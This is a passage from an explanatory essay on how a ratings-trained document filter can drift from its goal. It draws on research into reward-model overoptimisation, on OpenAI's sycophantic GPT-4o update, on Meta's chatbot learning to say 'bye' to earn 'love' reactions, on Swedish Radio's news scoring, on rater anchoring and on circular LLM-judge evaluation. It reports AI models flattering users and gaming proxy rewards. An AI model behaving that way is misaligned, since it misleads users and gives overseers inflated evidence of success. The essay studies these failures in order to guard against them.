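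The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The number α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains turn into losses. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, β × log d replaces β × d in the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

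Choosing ten items from 400 is about as selective as choosing the best of 40, for which d is 1.65. Whether that is too selective depends on β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes when choosing the best of about 1,400 items, so the institute could benefit from stricter selection. If β is 0.4, the peak comes at the best of 12, so the institute has already passed it. Both values of β are invented, and nobody has measured the curve for a filter like this one. In the experiments, β was smaller for larger reward models, and more data also reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance.

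Later tests have mostly supported the curve but limited what it implies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning version of the curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimization.

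Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how many comparisons it takes to support a given amount of selection. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The achievable gain grew roughly like this:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far selection may move the results, measured like d². If the number of comparisons is what limits the gain, and the gain is strictly proportional, going from 2,500 comparisons to 25,000 would raise it by only about 14 per cent. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to picking from a set of normally distributed values using noisy preferences, which is very close to what a filter does.

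The rise and fall isn't inevitable. Wahi describes other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, a proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the true reward stayed close to zero. The model got much better at producing the features that the proxy rewarded, but its legal reasoning didn't improve.

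A more serious obstacle to applying the curve to staff ratings is that the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and in Aouad and colleagues', is right by definition. These experiments measure the gap between a filter and its raters, whereas proxy relevance is the gap between the raters and the goal. Gao and colleagues list this second gap among the things their set-up leaves out. A filter could be on the rising part of their curve, predicting its raters better and better, and still send an organisation the wrong documents. Evidence of whether this happens has to come from systems that real people use.

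### What happened when companies trained on reactions

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the ratings were probably one cause among several.

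OpenAI's automated evaluations had shown no problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and launched the model because of the users' positive response. It later said this was the wrong decision. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so their approval was poor evidence that the training had worked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

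Meta has published more precise figures in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart-shaped "love" reaction, as only about one in a thousand does. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

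| | No weight on "love" | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "love" reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

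The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of "love" reactions from real users. But predicting a rating accurately doesn't help if the rating is the wrong target. Han and colleagues had also made sure that the reward model didn't simply favour long or short replies, and reply length hardly changed, but other shortcuts remained. They saw no obvious gaming at the lower weight, although about 60 per cent of the rise in "bye" had already happened at that weight.

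Another Meta team stopped optimising directly on such reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found four biases in models trained on users' reactions, particularly the thumbs-up. Each has a possible equivalent at the institute:

| Bias in the chat data | Possible equivalent at the institute |
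|---|---|
| Users skip a useful clarifying question and reward the final answer | Staff reward a ruling but not the early notice that told them to expect it |
| Users give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common | An agreeable conclusion earns a weak study an extra star |
| Some kinds of chat get far more approval, so the model learns to recognise the kind | Staff accept most court rulings, so the ranker favours any court ruling |
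| The model responds to the mood of earlier messages, not the quality of the latest reply | Staff rate a follow-up article on how they felt about the original story |

The third bias is probably the most likely in a small organisation, because it takes fewer ratings to train a ranker to recognise a type of document than to distinguish good examples of that type from bad ones.

Version 12 was over-optimised for the reward model. Nie and colleagues' model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on ordinary user conversations, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2 per cent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent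 as a warning and aims for about 60. It uses predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when ranking possible training examples.

Nie and colleagues' goal was engagement, which is itself a poor stand-in for what is good for users. Their results show that a reward model can fail even at the goal its owner chose.

### When selection amplifies agreement

Two 2026 papers examine why training on preferences can make a model more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for best-of-N selection, and it applies to any feature that an item either has or lacks:

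change in the feature's share = N × Cov(feature, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the pool that scores no higher than the item, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the feature tends to accompany high values of the other quantity. For N = 40, U^(N−1) is 0.68 for an item at the 99th percentile and only 0.02 for one at the 90th, so the result depends almost entirely on which items are at the very top. Articles that agree with staff could therefore dominate the email even if their average score is lower than that of the rest, provided their scores vary more.

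Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on quiz questions where a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Stricter selection produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others. Selection therefore strengthens whichever preference the scores already contain, whether for flattery or for correct answers.

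*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences and found that people's preference for agreeable replies was weaker than is usually assumed. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

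The differences between the datasets are more useful to the institute than the averages. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. The examples differed as well as the raters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters. But it suggests that a preference for agreement depends on who rates and what they think they are being asked.

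### How far this applies to a filter

Meta's chatbot could say "bye" as often as it was rewarded for doing so, but a filter can't add words to an article. If only three of the day's items have a feature that the filter overrates, that feature can fill at most three places. Wahi notes that selection in general returns only what was already in the pool, but can still favour items that the scorer overrates, and that a larger pool contains more of them. The institute's pool of 400 items a day is large enough to fill all ten places with agreeable articles.

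Much of what the chatbots' developers did was also selection. Best-of-n only selects among outputs, and Han and colleagues repeatedly trained their chatbot on the best of four replies. The institute's filter lacks most of this repetition, because today's selection doesn't make tomorrow's articles more agreeable, at least until authors adapt. Retraining the filter on ratings of its own choices brings some of the repetition back.

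There is a good case that thirty experts have little to worry about. They select only one item in 40, while researchers have had to test selections many times stricter to see how the curve behaves. They know the subject, share the institute's purpose and can answer a precise question, such as whether they would read an item before advising a client. Nobody is training a system through thousands of rounds of optimisation to please them. If the selections become absurd, they will see it in their email and can complain to whoever runs the filter. Under ordinary noise, a filter trained on imperfect ratings is still much better than no filter.

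I think that case holds for dramatic failures. The institute is unlikely to receive ten useless items, and would notice if it did. The case is weaker for gradual narrowing, because experts in one organisation have often read the same books and reached the same conclusions, so their errors are more alike than those of a random crowd. Having few ratings doesn't help either, since the features that a small ranker learns most easily are crude ones such as length and source. Staff also can't complain about good articles they never receive. The likely result is an email that satisfies everyone but contains one or two challenging items when it should contain five.

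### Limiting what ratings can do

The usual first remedy is to combine ratings with other signals. In the simplest case, a second score is as accurate as the filter's and its errors are unrelated, and averaging the two raises the email's average value from 1.65 to 1.91. The second score has to come from a source other than the ratings, such as a record of which documents staff cited in their advice. An LLM judge tuned on the same ratings would repeat many of the filter's errors.

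A signal with a larger weight can still have less influence on the ranking. Suppose the institute gives a usefulness score a weight of 0.7 and the ranker's predicted rating a weight of 0.3. If usefulness scores typically vary by 0.05 and predicted ratings by 0.25, their contributions vary by 0.035 and 0.075, so the predicted ratings have about twice as much influence on the order. Putting both signals on the same scale before weighting them avoids this. OpenAI's experience is a reason to compare the contributions again whenever anyone adds a signal, because a new signal reduces the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same.

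A second remedy is a minimum standard that an item must meet before its predicted rating counts. Han and colleagues suggest this for their chatbot, with "love" counting only when a reply is already helpful. Compare two items under equal weights:

| Item | Usefulness | Predicted rating | Average | With a minimum usefulness of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming but irrelevant essay | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | Excluded |
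| Regulator's annex | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Included |

Averaging puts the essay first, because a high predicted rating can make up for a low usefulness score. The minimum removes the essay but doesn't get the annex into the email, because the items that pass are still ranked by predicted rating. To include the annex, the institute could reserve two of the ten places for the items with the highest usefulness scores, whatever their predicted ratings.

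The institute could also correct for a known preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example where agreement adds 1 to an item's score, subtracting 1 from every agreeing item would restore the balance. But their penalty applies only where the user's belief is false, and the institute seldom knows which of its beliefs are false. If the evidence favours its position, good studies will tend to agree with it, and a penalty would exclude some of them. It would be safer to have someone who didn't write a recommendation rate the evidence about it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge replies to their own questions, though they haven't tested this.

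A limit on how much each update can change the selection is the filter's equivalent of CharacterFlywheel's 65 per cent rule. When the institute tries a new version on last month's items, it could hold the version back for review if it would replace more than three of the ten items in an average email. Small changes add up, so the institute should compare each new version with January's frozen ranker as well as with last week's.

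Such limits delay the problem but don't improve the target. When Gao and colleagues penalised their models for moving too far from the starting point, the effect was like stopping training early, with no better result for a given distance. By their analysis, retraining on fresh ratings helps with patterns that break down at the extremes, but not with ordinary noise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that limits of this kind give no protection against heavy-tailed errors. For example, a single absurd press release can enter the email without changing the ranking much.

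Less strict selection does help with those. The institute could draw its ten items at random from the 25 on the shortlist instead of taking the top ten. With ordinary errors, this would lower the email's average value from 1.65 to 1.39. In the example with eight overrated press releases, it would raise the average from 0.4 to about 1.0, because only three or so of them would get in on a typical day. The loss is modest for the protection it gives, though an institute that trusts its scores might prefer to draw only half of the items this way.

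OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative doubts even when its user tests look good. The institute could give the same power to one experienced reader. That person would review a week of a new version's choices before it replaced the old one, and could block it without proving what was wrong.

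## How the loop changes raters and the people whose work is rated

Outside authors have little reason to write for the policy institute's filter, because it serves only thirty people. But if the filter began to cover staff briefing notes too, the institute's staff would care about their scores and would be rating one another's work.

Since 2020, editors at Swedish Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, have rated their colleagues' stories, and a formula has turned the ratings into a running order. Its product owner says, half-jokingly, that anyone with high-school maths could follow the formula. No model learns from the ratings, which makes this a good case for studying how a scoring system changes raters and the people whose work they rate.

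### Swedish Radio's news score

Swedish Radio's 33 newsrooms publish about 350 audio clips a day, most of them one or two minutes long. Olle Zachrison, who was then in charge of digital news development there, explains that an experienced editor gives each clip three ratings before it goes out:

| Rating | Options |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | Extraordinary (dominates the day), large (exclusives and news that concerns many people), standard (new and relevant), light (narrow or a curiosity) |
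| Public service values | How well the clip does on a checklist |
| Life span | Short (traffic, sport), standard, long (investigations, in-depth analysis) |

The checklist covers whether the clip features a community that rarely gets coverage, includes the voices of people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, tells its story well in sound, or grew out of dialogue with listeners. By September 2021 it also seems to have included the broadcaster's own analysis of a difficult topic, according to an article in the European Broadcasting Union's magazine *tech-i* (2021).

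The system combines the three ratings into a score. Magnitude and freshness count most, and the score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. A strong story might start at 25 points and at the top of the playlist, but a couple of hours later a new, fairly ordinary story will overtake it.

Suppose an ordinary story starts at 15 points, a strong one starts at 25, and every story loses five points an hour. The strong story then ranks above any ordinary one published less than two hours after it, because each extra point offsets 12 minutes of age. If editors rate every story the same, the formula puts the newest first.

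Zachrison reports that local desks rated most items "standard" and that getting them to use the whole range was harder than expected. If 80 per cent of clips are "standard", at least 64 per cent of all pairs of clips tie on magnitude, the most important of the three ratings. The institute would have the same trouble if its staff gave nearly everything three stars. A quota would make raters vary their ratings, but on a quiet day a local desk would have to call something "large" when nothing was. Asking raters to pick the best two of the day's ten items would be a gentler way to get differences.

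Editors can also change a rating after publication. Zachrison told the Hamburg Media School that if they don't like the order the formula produces, they can adjust the news values, perhaps because the story was bigger than they first thought. This keeps people in control, but editors may sometimes rate a story "large" because they want the clip higher up, rather than because they think the news is big. Anyone who later trained a ranker on those ratings couldn't tell which reason applied. The institute should give its editors a "move to the top" button that leaves the rating unchanged.

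### From ratings to management data

The ratings soon had other uses. Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby observed the project and interviewed managers for *Managing Public Service* (2022). They found that a system presented as a way to automate news-sorting also supplied data about the newsrooms' internal work. Managers valued the data because it made that work easier to audit and let them standardise news judgement across the organisation. These aims were not in the original plan but emerged during the project.

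Zachrison presents a common standard as one of the system's main purposes. He told the Hamburg Media School that 26 local stations "can't have completely different ideas" about what makes a really important story. Both accounts could be right if a common standard had become an aim by the time he described it.

*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), a later paper about the same broadcaster, draws on an ethnography, a long period of close observation, that ran from 2018 to 2023. It argues that the system's main effects on the organisation came from the categories and the resulting data rather than the sorting, because reporters learned from the categories what kind of work the organisation valued, and managers could use the data to audit that work continuously and intervene. Reporters spent less time at their desks and became more inventive with sound.

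Swedish Radio agrees that the desks changed and is proud of it. Its own evaluation found that the system encouraged reporters to get out of the office more, and Zachrison describes editors asking what they could add to a story to raise its score. The two accounts differ mainly in their assessment of the change. Neither establishes exactly how much of it the ratings caused, since the period included the pandemic, which also affected how often reporters went out.

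If the ethnography is right about the categories, a published checklist and a manager who looks at the totals might be enough to produce most of these effects without any AI. The wording of the institute's rating questions would then influence what staff write, even if the filter gives those questions very little weight.

News organisations tend to find new uses for the data they hold. Kammer, Kristensen and Petrucci (2025) reviewed research on Nordic newsrooms in *Datafied news work* and found that the newsrooms consistently regard data as a resource but differ over when and how it becomes one. Carina Tenor, whose thesis on Swedish news companies is the subject of Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news*, compares journalists to nurses and teachers, whose professional ideals don't always show up in measurable data.

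Managers may be tempted to use the institute's rating log to judge staff, since it would show whose briefing notes colleagues reject, who rates nothing, and who disagrees with the director. Staff who expect this to come up in an appraisal have a reason to rate safely. The institute should therefore decide at the start who may see named ratings, and put the decision in writing, because good intentions at launch don't guarantee how the log will be used three years later. Managers could still see totals by subject, which wouldn't identify anyone and could reveal a topic that nobody is covering.

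### When adapting is success and when it is gaming

Swedish Radio wanted more reporting from the field, so reporters who went out to earn a better score were doing what it had asked of them. Goodhart's law is no objection to that. The trouble is that quite different kinds of behaviour can earn the same tick on the checklist. Suppose a hospital is closing:

| What happens | "On the scene"? | What listeners get |
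|---|---|---|
| A reporter goes to the hospital and interviews patients | Yes | Testimony that a phone call might have missed |
| A reporter reads an office-written script outside the hospital | Yes | Background noise |
| An editor ticks the box for a clip made at a desk | Yes | Nothing extra |
| A reporter drops a story about the hospital's accounts to do the interviews | Yes | A good clip, but no story about the accounts |

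The interviews are a success because they would have improved the coverage even if nobody had rated it. The script and the false tick improve only the rating, so they are gaming.

The dropped story is harder to classify and probably more common. The reporter did honest work and the editor rated it correctly, but the newsroom still lost an investigation that consisted of spreadsheets. Checking the ratings for accuracy would reveal no problem, so someone has to look at what the newsroom has stopped producing.

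The research also gives some reason to worry about background noise. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* says the categories prescribe news meant to evoke a sense of authenticity through sounds that convey place and presence. A clip can have those sounds without the reporter having been there, although going is often the easiest way to get them. In a 2023 dissertation on the broadcaster's playlists, Rolandsson found that managers encouraged journalists to make clips shorter, more to the point and richer in appealing environmental sounds. Their reason was that digital listeners are distracted, so this is not clear evidence of gaming. But it is closer to commercial practice than to the broadcaster's stated mission, and Rolandsson notes that the line between the two often became unclear.

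Some criteria are easier than others to meet without improving the work. An editor can check whether a clip includes someone affected by the news, but "strong emotions" is riskier because a reporter can add emotion to almost any story without necessarily making it better. The institute might find the same difference between "contains new evidence", which takes work to fake, and "clear and engaging", which an author can achieve by leaving out caveats.

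### The 32,600 clips

Swedish Radio analysed 32,600 of its clips, about three months' output, and found that those rated high on both news value and public service values had 30 to 40 per cent more listening. Zachrison gave the figure in an interview with The Fix, *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* A year earlier, *Technology and values aligned* (Kocik, 2023) reported 28 per cent more engagement for stories with the public service values.

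The score decides where a clip goes, so the difference in listening could come from position, from listeners liking public service journalism, or from both. According to the EBU article, clips with these values get a more prominent position and so reach more listeners. Position matters a lot in an audio playlist, because anyone who stops after three clips never hears the tenth. Suppose any clip would get 1,000 plays in first place and 740 in sixth. A score that lifted clips from sixth to first would then produce a 35 per cent difference in listening even if listeners didn't care about the qualities it rewards.

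Big news also draws listeners whether or not a reporter went out, and newsrooms tend to put their best people on it. A sample of 32,600 clips makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out these others.

Swedish Radio could test whether clips with high public service values get more listening because of their position by swapping neighbouring clips at random for a small share of its listeners. If these clips still get more listening than their neighbours when they come second as often as first, position isn't the reason. Comparing clips of equal magnitude would control for the effect of big news. Even then, the test would only measure what people listen to, and a public broadcaster has obligations beyond that.

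### When raters can see the prediction

Swedish Radio's editors give their first rating before the system produces a score. Many other systems show people a prediction before asking for their opinion, which changes the opinion they give.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested this on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. Users re-rated films they had already rated, and some saw a "prediction" that differed from their earlier rating. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction, but tended to move towards any prediction the site showed, whether or not it was accurate. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release reposted by innovations-report. Users also said they were dissatisfied when the predictions were bad, so the site couldn't have misled them indefinitely without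 losing their trust.

Those users were partly remembering films they had seen some time before. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) asked in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* whether the same thing happens when people have just experienced something. An earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives detailed figures for three laboratory experiments.

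In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers showed some of them a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and showed others one of 4.5. People who saw no number gave the episode 3.22 on average. The second experiment used a real recommender and raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 points, and the third did something similar with jokes.

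| Experiment | Shown a low number | Shown a high number | Pull per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, system described as an early test | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.08 |
| Television shows, real predictions altered | −0.12 | +0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real predictions altered | −0.53 | +0.53 | 0.35 |

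The middle columns give average ratings for the sitcom and, for the other two experiments, the average gap between people's ratings and the system's real prediction. The last column divides the difference between high and low by the three points separating the displayed numbers.

Seeing the predicted rating before rather than after the episode made no significant difference, so the prediction probably didn't change how much people enjoyed it. It seems to have affected them as they decided what rating to give. The prediction also influenced ratings much less when the experimenters called the system tentative and still in development, and the small remaining difference could be chance. People seem to treat a trusted prediction as information about what their rating should be.

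These were paid participants rating entertainment, and experts judging documents in their own field may be harder to influence. But the institute's staff often rate from a summary in a few seconds, when they have little else to go on. An LLM judge can also give a fluent reason for its score, which could make the score more persuasive or its mistakes easier to spot. If trust creates the pull, the pull should get stronger as the filter improves and staff come to rely on it.

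### Why the filter then looks better than it is

Take the pull from the joke experiment, 0.35 per point, and assume that it works the same way on the institute's staff:

rating given = own view + 0.35 × (prediction − own view)

The gap between the prediction and the rating is then 65 per cent of what it would have been if staff had not seen the prediction.

| Item | Prediction | Rating without seeing it | Rating after seeing it |
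|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's annex | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.95 |
| Press summary of a court ruling | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Article on drone licensing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Filter's average error** | | **1.8** | **1.2** |

If the institute began printing predictions in its email, the filter's measured error would immediately fall by about a third, even though the filter had not changed. A manager could easily mistake that for progress. Adomavicius and colleagues make the same point about recommenders in general, and add that anyone able to influence the predictions could use them to manipulate the ratings.

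The ratings are also worse training data. After retraining on them, the filter would predict 3.95 for an annex that deserves 5. If staff kept seeing annexes, each full round of retraining would cut the error to about a third, so the pull only delays the correction. Adding more raters doesn't help, because they all share the same bias.

The institute already has the filter's prediction and asks staff to rate items to get a second judgement. If a rater moves towards the prediction, the rating is partly a copy of it, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Moving towards a good prediction may still make a rating more accurate when the rater can't judge an item, such as a technical annex, and would otherwise guess.

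### Blind rating

In blind rating, a person rates an item without seeing the filter's score or anyone else's rating. The Unjournal does this for the second person who rates a suggested paper. The sitcom experiment shows that the score has to stay hidden until the rater has saved a rating, not just while they read.

Correcting the ratings afterwards is a poor substitute. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls that approach "very problematic", probably because the displayed number's effect varies so much between people and between items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the displayed number and the change in the rating ranged from −0.27 for one person to 0.87 for another. Subtracting the average effect from everyone's ratings would overcorrect some people's and undercorrect others'.

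Blind rating would take the institute almost no extra work. The email can leave out the scores and the LLM judge's reasons, and readers can see both after they click accept or reject. Some readers will then want to change their answer, and sometimes they will be right to, for example because the judge's reasons mention a deadline they had missed. The institute should keep both answers but measure the filter's accuracy only against the first.

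Staff can't be completely blind to the filter's judgement, because they can infer from an item's presence in the email that the filter rated it highly. Including a few unmarked audit items would make that inference less reliable, and the random order that guards against threshold priming would also stop staff from reading the top position as a sign of a high score.

If staff insist on seeing scores, the institute can at least measure the pull by hiding them from a random half of the staff each day. Suppose items with a prediction of 4.5 average 3.5 stars from people who can't see it and 3.9 from people who can. The pull is then 0.4 stars for each star of difference between the prediction and the rating people give without seeing it. With 120 ratings from each half, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.3, so a month or two of ratings would probably be enough to show whether the problem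 is serious.

### Whose ratings count

Participation is rarely equal when rating is voluntary. Suppose three members of the drone team rate all ten items every day, while the other 27 staff rate one each. The three supply 30 of the day's 57 ratings. If they accept 90 per cent of what they see and everyone else accepts 40 per cent, the result depends on how the institute counts:

| Method | Acceptance rate |
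|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 66% |
| No person counts for more than three ratings a day | 53% |
| Every person counts equally | 45% |

Counting people equally is also a problem, because a person who rates one item a day gives very noisy evidence. It would be better to assign each person two of the ten items at random each morning. That would produce 60 ratings a day, slightly more than before, with about six per item and without the imbalance.

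People also stop rating for reasons connected with the filter. Suppose twenty staff accept 70 per cent of items and ten accept only 30 per cent because the filter serves them badly. Overall acceptance is 57 per cent. If the ten stop rating, it rises to 70 per cent only because the least satisfied readers are no longer counted. The number of people rating should appear next to any acceptance rate.

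Senior staff can dominate the ratings even if they rate few items. If colleagues can see that the research director gave an article two stars, some will hesitate to give it five. Blind rating prevents this. The director's opinion may deserve extra weight on the institute's priorities, but not on whether the medical-device specialist needed a particular ruling.

Swedish Radio leaves the rating to its local desks, reasoning that they know their audiences best and that this should reduce metropolitan bias. But it also wants a common standard, which is hard to reconcile with local rating. A school closure may be the biggest story of the month in a small town and of no interest in Stockholm, and a single magnitude rating can't capture both. The institute could instead ask two questions, "Does your team need this?" and "Does everyone need this?", and use answers to the second to choose stories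 for the shared email.

The people closest to a story also have the most at stake in its rating. An editor who marks a clip "light" has to face the reporter who made it, and an editor who marks it "large" may have to defend that to another newsroom. "Standard" is the safest choice, which could be one reason local desks chose it so often, though most news really is ordinary. Zachrison mentions editors asking why an investigation was only "standard" when months of work had gone into it. It's natural for colleagues to ask this, but the effort behind a story is a poor measure of how much it matters to listeners.

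The opposite problem could arise if one desk rates its clips a grade too high. Those clips would rise in the shared playlist, giving the other desks a reason to do the same. Once every clip is rated "large", the ratings no longer affect the order, and the playlist shows the newest clips first again.

The institute could remove the author's name from its own briefing notes and have someone from another team rate them. But in an office of thirty, people will often guess who wrote what, and in radio they can hear the reporter's voice. Having outside raters re-rate a sample would help more. If they repeatedly grade one team's notes lower than the team does, the institute can correct that team's ratings as it would any lenient rater's.

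## How to test whether the selection still serves the goal

The policy institute could have its LLM judge grade the email every morning. This would cost little, but a rising grade would be weak evidence that the email had improved, because staff ratings shaped both the filter and the judge. The filter might only have got better at predicting the judge's grades.

Suppose staff find annexes dull and press summaries pleasant. A judge model trained on human ratings inherits the raters' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out, so the institute's judge gives annexes 1 out of 3 and press summaries 3. For the institute's advice, the annexes deserve 3 and the summaries 1. Circular evaluation then works like this:

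1. Developers train the ranker on the judge's labels, so it scores annexes low and press summaries high.
2. Three press summaries replace three annexes in the email.
3. The judge grades the new email.

| Contents of the email | Judge's average grade | Grade it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Seven good articles and three annexes | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Seven good articles and three press summaries | 3.0 | 2.4 |

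The judge's average rises by 0.6 while the email's real value falls by 0.6. Asking the same staff to rate the new email wouldn't reveal the problem either, just as users' approval of GPT-4o before its release didn't reveal the model's flattery.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, give a simpler example using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If you treated BM25's first ten results as the correct answers and then tested BM25 against them, it would get a perfect score. The flaw is obvious here, but it is harder to spot when the ranker and the grader are both language models.

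### Systems that adapt to their grader

In 2024 TREC tried using Umbrela, an open-source LLM judge, to grade the results of 75 search systems. Human assessors also graded the systems on 27 queries. The two sets of grades put the systems in much the same order, and the researchers who compared them concluded that Umbrela could replace the human assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that this agreement would weaken once developers adapted their systems to the judge.

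One of the 75 entries was built to show this. Its developers pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and put the highest-graded documents first. The entry ranked fifth under Umbrela's grades and 28th under the human grades.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every developer did something similar. They used Umbrela's grades to reorder each system's results, then graded the reordered results twice, once with Umbrela and once with the human judgements. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human judgements.

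The order of the systems also became less reliable. Among the top 60, Umbrela's ranking differed from the people's on 8 per cent of pairs before reordering and 18 per cent after. Among the top five after reordering, the rankings differed on seven of the ten pairs.

I find the inflated scores more convincing than the change in the systems' ranking. Among the top 20 systems, disagreement was already 24 per cent before the simulation and rose only to 28 per cent. Reordering every system's results with the same grades also makes the systems more alike, and 27 queries are too few to separate systems that score 0.68 and 0.72. The simulation is also an extreme case, because it used the same grades to order the results and to score them.

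The same experiment supports using LLM judges inside a filter. Reordering with Umbrela's grades consistently improved the systems' results under human assessment too. The team behind the fifth-place run also submitted a version of the track's baseline results reordered by an LLM judge, which raised the baseline from ninth to fourth place in the human grading. So the institute has good reason to let its judge help choose the ten items, as long as someone or something else grades the choice.

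### Rankers and judges of the same kind

Ranking and judging are both predictions of relevance, so an LLM judge may overrate an LLM ranker even when different teams built them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this on two TREC collections. They compared LLM rankers with rankings built directly from the human assessors' grades, some of which they deliberately damaged. These are some of the scores on the 2019 collection:

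| Ranking | Graded by people | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Built from the human grades | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| The same, with the top and bottom results swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Best LLM ranker | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

People graded both human-based rankings above the LLM ranker's, but Gemini graded the LLM ranker's higher. Balog and colleagues call this a substantial bias towards LLM rankers. They found no such bias towards LLM-rewritten text, so an LLM judge won't necessarily overrate AI-written articles.

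But the human column is circular too, because the top ranking was built from the same grades used to score it and so was bound to do well. The experiment shows that each kind of grader favours rankings made from its own kind of judgement, but it doesn't show how much worse the LLM ranker would be for a searcher.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned eight rankers from three families into judges and had them grade one another. Each tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. For example, two RankLLaMA models each placed itself first and the other second. Yet these rankers matched or beat Umbrela in about 40 to 50 per cent of comparisons with human assessors. A judge can therefore pass a check against people's grades and still be biased towards the filter it helped to build.

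A judge from a different model family avoids the most direct form of this bias. Valence, a company that makes an AI coach for workplaces, uses separate LLMs to write and to score its coaching, according to Dietz, Zendel and colleagues. The protection is partial because different models learn from much of the same text. Changing judges also changes the scores. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, compared 42 sets of LLM grades for one collection and found that many ranked systems consistently but gave them higher or lower scores. If the institute brings in a second judge, that judge should grade both the old filter and the new one.

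### Fresh judgements of an old collection

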